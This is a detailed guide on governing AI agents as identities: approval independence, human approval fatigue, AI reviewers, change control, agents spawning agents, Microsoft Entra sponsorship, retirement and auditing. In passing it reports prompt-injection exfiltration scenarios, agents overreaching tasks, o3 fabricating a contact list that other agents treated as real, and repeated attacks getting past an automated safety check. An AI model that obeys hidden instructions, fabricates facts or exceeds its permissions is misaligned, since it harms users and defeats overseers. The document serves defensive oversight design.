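With a second checker, detection rose from 63.2% to 82.5% among nurses with at least five years' experience. Among newer nurses it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. Even if two checkers tended to miss the same errors, together they would catch at least as many as one, so if the drop is real, the nurses must have checked less carefully. The trial found signs of this "social loafing", in which people do less when they share a task. Newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

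Outside experiments, the second check is rarely independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers in a children's hospital watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double check. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got two independent checks. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Nurses who chose to double-check when they didn't have to made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful or picked the doses that worried them.

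Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues found in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) that two nurses in a simulation caught more errors than one but still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two checkers do better than one.

An approver who opens a request and sees "Security: approved" at the top is like a second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer before checking a dose. An easy remedy is to hide earlier decisions until each reviewer has recorded their own. The comparison is otherwise loose, because a nurse can check the dose against a prescription, while no document lists the right permissions for a new agent. But an approver can take a day over a request, which a nurse with a waiting patient can't do.

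In identity governance, managers sometimes rubber-stamp access reviews, confirming long lists of rights without reading them. Controlled measurements of this are hard to find, and an organization's own records may not reveal it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, likewise notes that a documented double check in a hospital doesn't necessarily mean that two people thought about the dose. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons for skipped checks, and managers who confirm access rights are likely to recognize all three.

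### How people answer agents' own requests

There is now a lot of data on people approving single actions by AI agents. Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests, and the testers had none of their own projects at risk. Still, the decline during a session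 fits the idea that people stop reading the requests.

The form of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better requests help. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

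Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

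Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Both of those versions let through seven of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, so even the best screen did not solve the problem that a delegation map is supposed to solve.

All of this research concerns one person judging one action, often by that person's own agent and within seconds. Someone approving a new agent judges a whole design for other people to use, and may see only a few requests a week. People may look harder at larger decisions, since Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, though, rather than because they have found a danger. No study seems to have measured directly how many faulty requests for new agents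 an approver catches, or how many more a second approver would catch.

### When the reviewers are dishonest

The calculation for missed faults doesn't apply if a supplier bribes both the clerk and her approver. Many organizations expect the two-person rule, also called the "four-eyes principle", to make bribery harder. Schikora (2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*.

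A participant playing a company could bribe an official, who could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favor. Returning the favor cost the official a little, benefited the company and did greater harm to the public, represented by other participants or by a donation to charity. The same people played together for ten rounds. In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could message each other for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice prevailed.

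A single official completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. If two officials had each agreed independently at that rate, the veto would have cut the completion rate to about 6%. Instead, pairs completed 47% of the deals when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Schikora's analysis of the messages suggests that pairs were better at working out how to profit from a lasting relationship with the briber, and that this reasoning displaced their concern for the public.

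Later results are less negative. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the two people on the briber's side. They found no effect when the game was played once, but smaller or fewer bribes when it was repeated. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

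The games were for small sums, and nobody risked a job or prison. Someone who takes a bribe to approve the purchasing agent risks both and leaves a record. But Schikora's pairs had the advantages of staying together for every round and being able to talk before deciding. A company could remove both advantages by assigning approvers at random and having them decide separately. Random assignment would also deter a clerk from approaching a friendly manager, because she wouldn't know in advance who would get her request.

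### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer can compare every permission in a request with the stated purpose in seconds, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053) and did no worse late in a session. Anthropic also describes a case from its own operations that resembles the review of a new agent. When Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control to set up read-only access to billing data, the check caught the mismatch.

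The experiment also shows that a tired person adds little to such a check. The automated check let through 116 commands, and the testers rejected six of those, so 110 got past both. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the automated check missed seem to have been somewhat harder for people to catch too.

People can also approve overreaching actions that an AI reviewer has referred to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. For one group, an AI check allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven, and people approved them 46% of the time.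 The group that had to decide on every action approved them 40% of the time. Some participants may have liked the extra help, since most approved an unrequested call to the airport.

If the AI reviews a request first and finds nothing, the person may review it less carefully. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) reports that over five occasions, those working with a robot found 3.3 defects on average, and those working alone found 4.2. So an AI is useful for checking requests first and returning incomplete ones, where a mistake does little harm. For judging risk, it should review the request after the approver or at the same time, and the approver should see its findings only after recording a provisional decision. If the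 two disagree, the approver should have to respond to the AI's objection in writing.

AI reviewers also miss things. Yan also had a model classify software tools by what they can do, based on their descriptions. In a simulation of rules banning a category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five got inconsistent labels for their actions. Reviewing with a different model from the agent's makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out, because both models may depend on the same misleading description.

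A dishonest builder can also try repeatedly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and after improvements the check still missed 7% of them. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were harsher than normal use. But if each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, a builder who tried ten times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The platform should therefore show the approver every earlier version of the request and why each was rejected.

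An AI reviewer can't be held accountable for a decision or explain it to an auditor with any authority, so the approver's field in the register has to name a person. That person remains responsible even after following the AI's advice. The AI reviewer also has to have someone responsible for it, who should not be a builder, because whoever can edit its instructions can decide what it overlooks. Changes to the reviewer's model or instructions should need approval, like changes to any other agent.

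## Keeping an approval valid after the agent goes live

An approver agrees to one version of an agent, but the agent often changes within weeks. For example, its builder may rewrite part of the instructions, a colleague may ask to use it, or the vendor may replace the model. A platform can block many of these changes by comparing the agent's hash with that of the approved version. But if every spelling correction requires another full review, builders will stop correcting mistakes or look for a way around the block. The company therefore has to decide in advance which changes require a new review.

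### How an approved agent changes

The size of an edit to the instructions is a poor predictor of its effect. If the purchasing agent's instructions include "Do not order from a supplier whose contract has expired", deleting "not" reverses the rule.

A new tool can matter even if it only reads information. With web search, the purchasing agent would read pages written by strangers, and its search terms could reveal suppliers' prices. A new model version can make different choices from the same instructions, so the clerk's 46 matches out of 50 are evidence only about the old model. Pinning the version postpones this problem until the vendor withdraws the old model. Sharing the agent with more people doesn't change it, but lets them give it orders, and if the agent has its own identity, they all gain some use of its permissions.

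Memory is the hardest part to control. Some agents save notes from one run to the next, so a hash that included the notes would change every day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an example from mid-2025, when four agents were organizing an event in a public experiment called the AI Village. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

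The purchasing agent could make a similar mistake if a supplier claimed by email that its contract ran until 2028 and the agent saved the claim as a fact. The approver can't approve each note, but can approve rules for the memory, such as what the agent may save and for how long. Reid and colleagues recommend checking facts periodically against an outside source and marking which records someone has verified. The agent should look up contract dates in the archive before every order and ignore any dates in its notes.

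### Which changes need a new approval

In a light approval, one reviewer who had no part in the change compares the two versions and can refuse the change or send it for full approval. In a full approval, the tests are run again and every reviewer makes a new decision. The grades below are judgments for an agent like the clerk's, which can spend money within limits that the finance system enforces.

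| Change | New approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New icon | None | It doesn't affect what the agent does |
| Lower spending limit | None | The worst possible loss gets smaller |
| Reworded instructions | Light | A small edit can reverse a rule, but the finance system still limits the damage |
| Removal of a tool | Light | The agent may have needed it for a check, such as looking up contracts |
| New version of an approved tool | Light | It may send data somewhere new |
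| New model version | Light, after repeating the tests | The old results no longer apply |
| New owner or sponsor | Light | The new person may also be the approver |
| A few more users in purchasing | Light | They may lack the authority to place orders themselves |
| Sharing with the whole company | Full | Many more people can direct its spending |
| New tool that changes data or contacts outsiders | Full | The agent can do a new kind of harm |
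| New permission or higher limit | Full | The approver accepted a smaller possible loss |
| Change from borrowed access to its own identity | Full | The user's permissions no longer limit it |
| New purpose | Full | Nobody has judged whether the new task is worth the risk |
| Ability to create other agents | Full | One approval could lead to many agents |

If nothing outside the model limits what an agent can do, new instructions or a new model should require full approval, because the model's behavior is then the main safeguard.

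The platform should assign the grade from the settings that changed, since a builder could call any change minor. It should also compare each new version with the last one that received a full approval. If the clerk adds five users a month, each change looks minor, and comparing only with the previous month's version would never trigger a full review, even though 60 more people could use the agent after a year.

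Anyone responsible for the agent should be able to remove a permission immediately in an emergency. Restoring it should require approval, like any other change.

### Agents that create agents

Some agents can start other agents, and whether a new agent needs its own approval depends on whether it has its own account and outlasts the task. The purchasing agent might start a helper to read a 90-page quotation. The helper works under the purchasing agent's access and ends with the task, so it needs no approval of its own if the approver knew that the purchasing agent could start helpers. But if the purchasing agent creates a permanent agent with its own account to chase late deliveries, that agent is a new identity and needs a register entry and an approval, just as it would if the clerk had built it.

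A new agent, even one called a "helper" or "sub-agent", counts as lasting if it has its own credentials, if a schedule can restart it, or if it would keep running after its parent stopped. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which someone shuts down a supervising agent while the agents it started keep running unnoticed. They recommend that shutting down a parent also shut down everything it started.

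Entra requires a sponsor for every lasting agent identity. According to Microsoft, a program that creates one with no user involved has to name the sponsor itself. Microsoft doesn't mention asking the person named, so the head of purchasing could become answerable for an agent he has never heard of. The company should treat such a sponsorship as provisional and keep the agent switched off until the sponsor accepts.

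A program can also own an agent identity, and Microsoft lets owners re-enable an identity that has been disabled. A faulty program could therefore restart an agent that its sponsor had stopped. When one agent creates another, the new agent's owner should be a person.

### Limits on a chain of agents

A child agent should never have a permission that its parent lacks:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

An agent (the parent) must not create another agent (the child) with permissions the parent lacks. Otherwise, an agent that can't pay suppliers could create one that can, and tell it to pay. The child's permissions include those it inherits from its blueprint, which may be broader than the parent's. The rule also has to hold after creation. If the finance administrator withdraws a permission from the parent, its children must lose it too, and Reid and colleagues add that the change has to interrupt work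 already in progress.

This rule also simplifies the conflict check on people. If every child c₁ to cₙ stays within its parent's permissions, then:

P(parent) ∪ P(c₁) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ) = P(parent)

The person who controls the agent gains no new kind of access when it creates child agents, however many it creates. The company needs another check only if someone else gains control of a child. A child should have less access than its parent. For example, a child that only reads quotations doesn't need permission to place orders, even if its parent has it. South warned in 2025 that chains of agents lacked clear mechanisms for narrowing access at each step, so a company shouldn't assume that its platform does this.

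The rule doesn't limit amounts. If the finance system allows each account $20,000 of orders a day and the purchasing agent creates 250 identities, they can spend $5 million a day without any of them exceeding its limit. The daily limit has to cover the combined orders of the parent agent and all its descendants.

The number of helpers and their lifetimes need caps as well. If every agent may start five others and the chain may continue for three generations, one agent can produce 155 more (5 + 25 + 125), compared with only five if helpers can't start helpers. A helper that reads quotations might expire after an hour, so it would stop by then even if its shutdown failed. A cap on open approval requests is also sensible, because a malfunctioning agent could otherwise send its approver hundreds.

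Every chain of agents that create other agents should lead back to a named person. The register can record the parent of each lasting agent, and the first agent's sponsor can be responsible for all of its descendants except those that someone else has agreed to take on. If the chain leads back only to "the automation team", no specific person has to act when one of the agents misbehaves.

Finally, agents may request new agents, just as they may request permissions, but only a person may approve them.

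### Can one person's agents approve each other?

The clerk could get around these rules by using one agent to request a new payment agent and another to approve it. The request would pass a check that compares account names, because the two agents have different accounts and neither is hers.

The objection is right about such checks. To catch the clerk, the platform would have to compare the people who control the two accounts:

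controllers(requester) ∩ controllers(approver) = ∅

With this rule, the clerk's second agent couldn't approve anything for her first. Even if different people controlled the two agents, one agent's approval of the other's request would be weak evidence. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also say that agents tend to adopt the majority's view. Using models from different companies may help, but the AI Village already had such a mix.

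Requiring a human approver therefore answers most of the objection. It adds little work for helpers, which need no separate approval while they stay within their parent's limits. But if the manager who approves new agents lets an AI assistant handle his inbox with his own access, the assistant might press "approve" for him, and the record would show his name. The clerk wouldn't need to control the assistant if she could get it to approve with a well-worded request. The approval page should therefore require something an agent can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key.

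### Approving a template

When a company approves a template, it approves every agent that people or programs later make from it. This saves work, but a fault missed in the review reaches every copy. If each review has a 2% chance of letting a serious fault through, 50 separate reviews will let through one faulty agent on average. A single review of a template with 50 copies has the same average, but it lets through either no faulty agents or 50. However, the reviewer can spend ten hours on the template and still take less time than 50 half-hour reviews would.

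Approving a template instead of each agent is acceptable when the approver can work out the worst agent that someone could build from it. For a template that answers questions about a department's public documents, a builder might choose only the department and the folder. The template would fix the instructions, tools and permissions, and the approval would set a maximum number of copies and an expiry date. Each copy would still need a sponsor and a register entry. If builders can write their own instructions or add tools, the approval covers only a type of account, so each agent needs its own review.

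An Entra blueprint is often closer to an account type. Microsoft says Copilot Studio creates a blueprint automatically when someone creates the first agent identity in an environment. Later agents in that environment may have quite different jobs, so a reader could infer little about any of them from the blueprint's approval.

Agents that share a blueprint also share a credential. If 30 agents use the credential and one program leaks it, the company has to replace it for all 30. The purchasing agent can spend money, so it should have its own blueprint.

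### Renewing the approval

An approval should expire even if nobody has changed the agent, because the company changes. The purchasing department may have a new finance system, or a permission that was harmless last year may now give the agent access to salary files.

Renewal can become another rubber stamp if the sponsor only has to answer "Do you still need this agent?" A more useful form would show the sponsor how many orders the agent placed, which permissions it never used and how it differs from the approved version. The sponsor can then confirm the purpose, and the approver can decide whether the risk is still acceptable. *Control 2.26*, another part of the framework for financial firms, requires active human approval and a written business justification before anyone renews a shared agent's access.

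Companies should also stagger renewal dates. If a company registers 180 agents during an amnesty and approves them all for one year, it will have 180 renewals due in the same month. At half an hour each, that is 90 hours of work. Spreading the renewals evenly over a year would reduce this to 15 renewals, or seven and a half hours of work, a month.

In May 2026 a Microsoft employee said that companies still did these periodic reviews manually and that more automation was planned. Microsoft has since added lifecycle policies to Entra as a preview feature, which is still being tested. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the change log for Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, and can set a grace period before Entra acts against an agent.

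### When the sponsor leaves

In Entra, sponsorship of an agent passes to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft's overview calls this automatic, but Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes the transfer as a workflow task that works only if the directory lists a manager for the sponsor. The ready-made template for this workflow requires an Agent 365 license, according to *Lifecycle Workflow Templates* (2026). It is unclear what the automatic transfer does when the manager field is empty, but a company can find out by making a test user with no manager the sponsor of a harmless agent and then removing the user.

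The overview describes an automatic transfer of agents' sponsorship only when their sponsor leaves the company. If the head of purchasing moves to marketing, he may remain the sponsor of agents he no longer understands unless the company has set up a workflow for job changes.

A manager who takes over an agent's sponsorship may not know about the agent. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without a notification workflow, the sponsorship passes silently and the agent keeps its permissions. Even a notification may not help much, because Microsoft's sample email tells the manager that they have taken over someone's agent sponsorships but doesn't name the agents.

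Sponsorship also tends to move up the hierarchy. If two managers who each sponsor 12 agents leave, all 24 agents pass to their operations director rather than to the managers' successors. If the director then leaves, the agents pass to the chief executive, who is even less likely to know what they do. A transfer can also break the rule that an agent's approver may not be its sponsor. This happens if the director approved the purchasing agent and later inherits it from the head of purchasing.

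A company can fix most of this by editing the email and adding a deadline. The email should list each agent's purpose, permissions, recent activity and owner, and ask the manager to accept the agent, pass it to someone else or retire it within, say, 14 days. It should go out before the old sponsor's last day, so the manager can still ask them questions. If the manager doesn't answer, the company could stop an unimportant agent, but stopping one that runs payroll because a director is on holiday would do more harm than good. For important agents, the company should alert someone senior, much as *Control 2.26* involves the AI governance lead.

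### Stopping an agent

A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can re-enable it. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) explains that disabling an agent blocks its users and prevents Entra from issuing it new tokens. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records that Microsoft's documentation listed enabling among the sponsor's rights until Microsoft corrected it in September 2026.

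This lets the sponsor stop an agent in an emergency but not restart one that somebody else has stopped. An owner can still restart an agent without the sponsor's consent, so the company should require the agreement of whoever stopped it and send an alert whenever anyone re-enables an agent. It should also make sure that an owner or administrator is easy to reach, including outside working hours, because a sponsor who can't undo a mistake may hesitate to stop an agent that looks suspicious.

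Entra can also stop agents that nobody uses. A preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it a year later. An administrator has to turn the policy on and can choose which agents it covers. Because Entra doesn't require agents to have owners, the warning may reach nobody unless the administrator also names fallback recipients.

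Disabling inactive agents would suit an abandoned pilot, but it could also disable an agent that helps with the annual stock count. That agent needs an exemption and its own expiry date. Leaving an unneeded agent running is more dangerous. If a clerk resigns and her agent keeps ordering parts every day, the agent never counts as inactive, even if nobody needs the parts. Only a renewal requirement or a review of the agent's work would catch the problem.

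### Removing an agent

An organization retiring an agent should disable it before deleting it, because somebody may still depend on it. Microsoft recommends stopping Foundry agents rather than deleting them, since deletion permanently removes resources and can affect other organizations. Waiting a month after disabling an agent gives users time to complain, but an agent that works only at the end of the year needs a longer wait.

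Disabling the purchasing agent in Entra doesn't cancel every credential it uses. It may still have a key from the model vendor, a login to a supplier's website and a token for the clerk's mailbox. Someone has to revoke each of these where it was issued. The credential in Entra belongs to the blueprint, so the company can delete it only if no other agent needs it.

The finance administrator should then remove the agent's role in the finance system, and someone should end its group memberships and access packages. Microsoft says that re-enabling a disabled agent restores its access, so anyone who can re-enable the agent can also give it back any permissions that were not removed.

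When an agent is retired, the company should normally delete its copies of quotations and saved notes, which have no further use and may contain suppliers' prices. The company should keep the order history and logs for as long as auditors or the law require. Owners can permanently delete an agent's identity, so if the agent handled money, someone other than its builder should confirm that the company has kept these records before the owner deletes anything.

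Other agents may depend on the one being retired. The delivery agent might need the purchasing agent's order numbers, or it might be the purchasing agent's child and need to stop as well. If a company deletes a blueprint, Entra runs a background process that deletes every agent identity made from it. Microsoft allows 30 days to restore them. A company that wants to retire one agent should therefore delete that agent's identity, not the blueprint it shares with others.

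Some agents have a user account in addition to their identity so that they can use services such as email. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether deleting a blueprint also deletes these accounts. According to the page on deletion, Entra removes them, but Microsoft says elsewhere that they remain, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them manually. An administrator should check for leftover accounts.

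The agent's entry should stay in the register, marked as retired, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who confirmed the removal. An investigator who finds the agent's account in an old log will need to know what the agent was. If the account logs in again, the company will know from the entry that the removal failed.

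## Testing the controls and judging what carries over from identity governance

An auditor can test whether a company follows its rules for agents by comparing the agent register with other records, checking the approvals for a sample of agents, and attempting approvals that the platform should block. Auditors already test employees' accounts in much the same way. Most other identity governance practices also work for agents, though several need changes.

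### Testing the register in both directions

An auditor can pick the purchasing agent's entry in the register and confirm that the agent exists and matches its description. This check cannot reveal agents that have no entry. To find those, the auditor has to start from the systems where agents work and look for each agent in the register.

A good place to start is the finance system, where the auditor might take 25 recent orders and ask who or what placed each one. If an agent borrowed the clerk's access, the log may show only her name, so the sample should include some orders that a person probably didn't place, such as one at 3 a.m. or one of 40 in the same minute.

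The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically reconciling the registry with the agents actually running. An auditor can test this by having someone create a harmless unregistered agent and timing how long the company takes to notice it. If the company reconciles once a month, an agent created on a random day will run for about two weeks on average before reconciliation could find it.

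All of these tests depend on logs that nobody has altered. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete audit records before it goes ahead. The auditor can test the write restriction by signing in with the purchasing agent's credentials and trying to change a log entry.

### Checking a sample of approvals

For each agent in the sample, the auditor needs answers to five questions:

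| Question | Where to look | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone approve the agent before it started? | The approval record and the platform's activation log | The agent started first, or nobody approved it |
| Was the approver independent? | The roles people held on the day of the approval | The approver was also the requester, builder, owner or sponsor |
| Does the approval cover the version now running? | The hashes of the approved and current versions | They differ, and the change needed a new approval |
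| Does the agent have only the permissions in its approval? | Each connected system, and the agent's blueprint | It has an extra permission |
| Did the approver have evidence? | The test results and the reviewers' comments | Nobody tested the agent |

The dates should come from the systems' own logs, because someone can backdate a register entry. Time zones also cause mistakes. Suppose that one winter day the approval record shows 16:10 in New York and the activation log shows 20:45 in UTC, the international reference time. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter, so the manager approved the agent at 21:10 UTC, 25 minutes after it had started. Without the conversion, the approval appears to have come more than four hours before the start.

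The auditor also has to check which roles people held when they approved the agent. If a manager approved the purchasing agent in January and became its sponsor in March, the approval was independent, though the agent now needs a different approver. If the manager had instead helped build the agent in December and given up the builder role before approving it, the approval would not have been independent, even if the current list of roles shows no conflict.

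### What 60 clean agents can prove

Suppose the auditor checks 60 agents at random and finds no breach. If a share p of all the agents were in breach, the probability of a clean sample would be:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. Auditors can get nearly the same answer by dividing three by the sample size:

3 / 60 = 5%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the agents are in breach. In a company with 1,000 agents, almost 50 could still lack a valid approval. A sample of 150 with no breaches would lower the limit to 2%.

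One breach among the 60 would raise the limit to just under 8%. But the auditor should find out how that breach happened before relying on any percentage, because a builder who discovered a way around the approval page may have used it 20 times.

The calculation works only if every agent had a chance of being in the sample. In the earlier example of estimating from two lists, a company had found 150 agents and probably had about 30 more. Suppose it registers the 150 and properly approves them all. A sample of 60 from the register will contain no breaches, and the auditor might conclude that fewer than 5% of the company's agents are in breach. The true figure is about 17% (30/180), because the other 30 have no approval.

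A random sample of 60 from all 180 would have included about ten of those agents, but there is no complete list to sample from. The auditor can get closer to one by building a list from the directory, the agent platforms, the app consents and the finance system's log, without using the register. The audit report should then state the 5% limit for the agents on that list and separately estimate how many are missing from it.

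Sampling 60 orders instead of 60 agents requires no list of agents, but it favors agents that order often. An agent that places 100 orders a week is 100 times as likely to appear as one that places a single order. A clean sample therefore puts an upper limit on the share of orders that came from unapproved agents, but many unapproved agents that rarely order anything could still exist.

Random samples are also a poor way to check a few dangerous agents. If 20 of the 1,000 agents can spend money, a sample of 60 will include only about one on average. The auditor should check all 20 and sample the rest.

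### Trying to approve one's own agent

A sample of approvals shows what people did, but not what the platform would have let them do. It might have accepted self-approval all year without anyone trying it. The auditor should therefore try, using an ordinary builder's account and a harmless agent with no permissions:

- Approve the agent from the builder's account, first on the approval page and then through the platform's programming interface.
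- Add the builder to the approvers' group and try again.
- Approve it from a second account, or through another agent, that the same builder controls.
- Get a genuine approval from a colleague, change the instructions and switch on the changed version.

Every attempt should fail and alert someone outside the team that runs the platform. One attempt by each route is usually enough, because the platform applies a fixed rule and should refuse the same request every time. Testing an AI model's behavior, by contrast, can take hundreds of runs.

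However, the attempt shows only that the rule worked that day. The auditor also needs the history of the platform's settings, because an administrator could have turned the rule off for a week in June to clear a backlog. The test should run on the live platform, since a test copy may have different settings. A security manager should know about the test in advance, and somebody has to delete the test agent afterward.

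### Weak governance before agents arrived

Companies often managed software accounts badly before they had AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would need 2,400 hours to review every account once, spending one minute on each.

A breach at Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, shows how hard it is to keep track of service accounts. In October 2023, attackers broke into the support system of Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, and obtained some of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced most of them but left one token and three service-account credentials unchanged because it mistakenly believed they were unused. In November, an attacker used them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source code system.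 A register showing when each credential was last used might have corrected the mistake.

Software robots, which repeat a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes in office software, are a closer comparison because organizations often gave them accounts and wrote rules for them. In 2023 the inspector general of the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, found that the agency's robot program had not followed its own security requirements. Managers had removed or changed some requirements instead of meeting them. The program also had no process for removing a retired robot's access, so some kept access they no longer needed.

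Low-code apps, which people build with little or no programming, show why default settings matter. In 2021 the security company UpGuard found 38 million records exposed on websites that 47 organizations had built with Microsoft's Power Apps. The records included job applicants' Social Security numbers and information from COVID-19 contact tracing. The data was public unless the builder had turned on a permission setting, and many builders hadn't. Microsoft later changed the default.

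No AI model caused these problems, but they suggest that an organization that can't retire a robot or find an old token will have the same trouble with agents, whatever it decides about approval. Agents are also harder to review than robots, because a robot repeats the same steps and a reviewer who watches it once has a good idea of what it will do next month.

### Which practices carry over

| Practice | What it does today | Does it carry over to agents? |
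|---|---|---|
| Joiner, mover and leaver processes | Give, adjust and remove access as employees arrive, change jobs and leave | With changes |
| Automatic access by job title | Gives new employees the access that their colleagues have | Not at all |
| Access requests | Let someone ask for access and someone else decide | With changes |
| Conflict rules | Prevent one person from holding a dangerous combination of permissions | The rules do, but the checks need changes |
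| Access reviews | Have a manager periodically confirm or remove access | With changes |
| Privileged-access management | Locks away powerful credentials and lends them out for short periods | Mostly unchanged |
| Service-account management | Gives each program its own account, a responsible person and regularly replaced keys | Unchanged, as a minimum |

**Joiner, mover and leaver processes** start from the personnel system's record of when employees are due to arrive, move or leave. An agent has no such record, so the company has to define equivalent events. Its approval can count as joining, a new purpose or permission as a move, and its expiry date as leaving. The process also has to start when the agent's owner or sponsor leaves. An auditor can test this by taking 20 employees who left in the past six months and looking for agents that they still own or sponsor, or that still use their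 tokens.

Some of the technology already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for NIST, suggests using SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across several systems. SCIM could remove the purchasing agent's accounts from every system that supports the standard, but it doesn't control what the agent may do, and it is poorly suited to a helper that exists for ten seconds.

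Automatic access by job title is the one identity governance practice that companies should not apply to agents. A new purchasing clerk needs roughly the same access as the other clerks, but two agents in the purchasing department may have nothing in common. An agent that only compares quotations shouldn't receive permission to place orders just because another agent has it.

**Access requests** need the most thought. The form and the independent approver carry over, but the process depends on the requester knowing what access the job will take. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, and they leave the question open. One answer is to give the agent little access at first and let it request more.

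SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, told NIST that each agent should have a unique identifier in its operating environment, with its permissions attached to that environment. An agent that needs more permissions should send a self-contained request that someone can review later without reconstructing the conversation. This is good advice, but SpruceID would also let another authorized agent decide the request, which would weaken the separation of duties.

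Sending every request to a person isn't a good alternative, because people start to approve out of habit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, compares this to an attack in which a thief keeps sending sign-in prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to stop the prompts. If the purchasing agent asks for the same extra access ten times a week, the finance administrator should decide once whether it belongs in the agent's role.

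Conflict rules don't need rewriting, but the software that checks them has to evaluate each person's effective access rather than each account separately.

**Access reviews** are weaker for agents than for employees. A manager usually knows what an employee does all day and can ask about an odd permission. An agent's list of permissions shows only what it could do. A reader who commented on NIST's post argued that identity management can't simply be extended to agents, because permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. So the reviewer also needs a record of the agent's actions. With so many accounts per employee, a company also has to let unused access expire automatically and reserve human review for the agents that can do serious damage.

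**Privileged-access management** may fit agents best. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials, issued when needed, for an agent's high-impact actions. Otsuka and colleagues describe a vault that goes further by keeping the real credential from the agent, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal it. The agent presents a reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that call. PocketOS might have kept its database if the token its coding agent found had been in such a vault.

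Having a person approve every use of a credential is one practice that needs to change for agents. An administrator may use a powerful password twice a week, so a colleague can approve each use, but an agent might need a credential 500 times a day. The company has to set rules for routine uses in advance and keep human approval for rare ones, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

**Service-account management** applies to agents unchanged, but many companies haven't applied it even to ordinary software. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

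Good service-account management isn't enough for an agent, because a valid credential identifies the account that is acting but doesn't show whether the agent is still doing its job. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can be properly authenticated and follow a hidden instruction a moment later.

### Whether agents need a new kind of identity system

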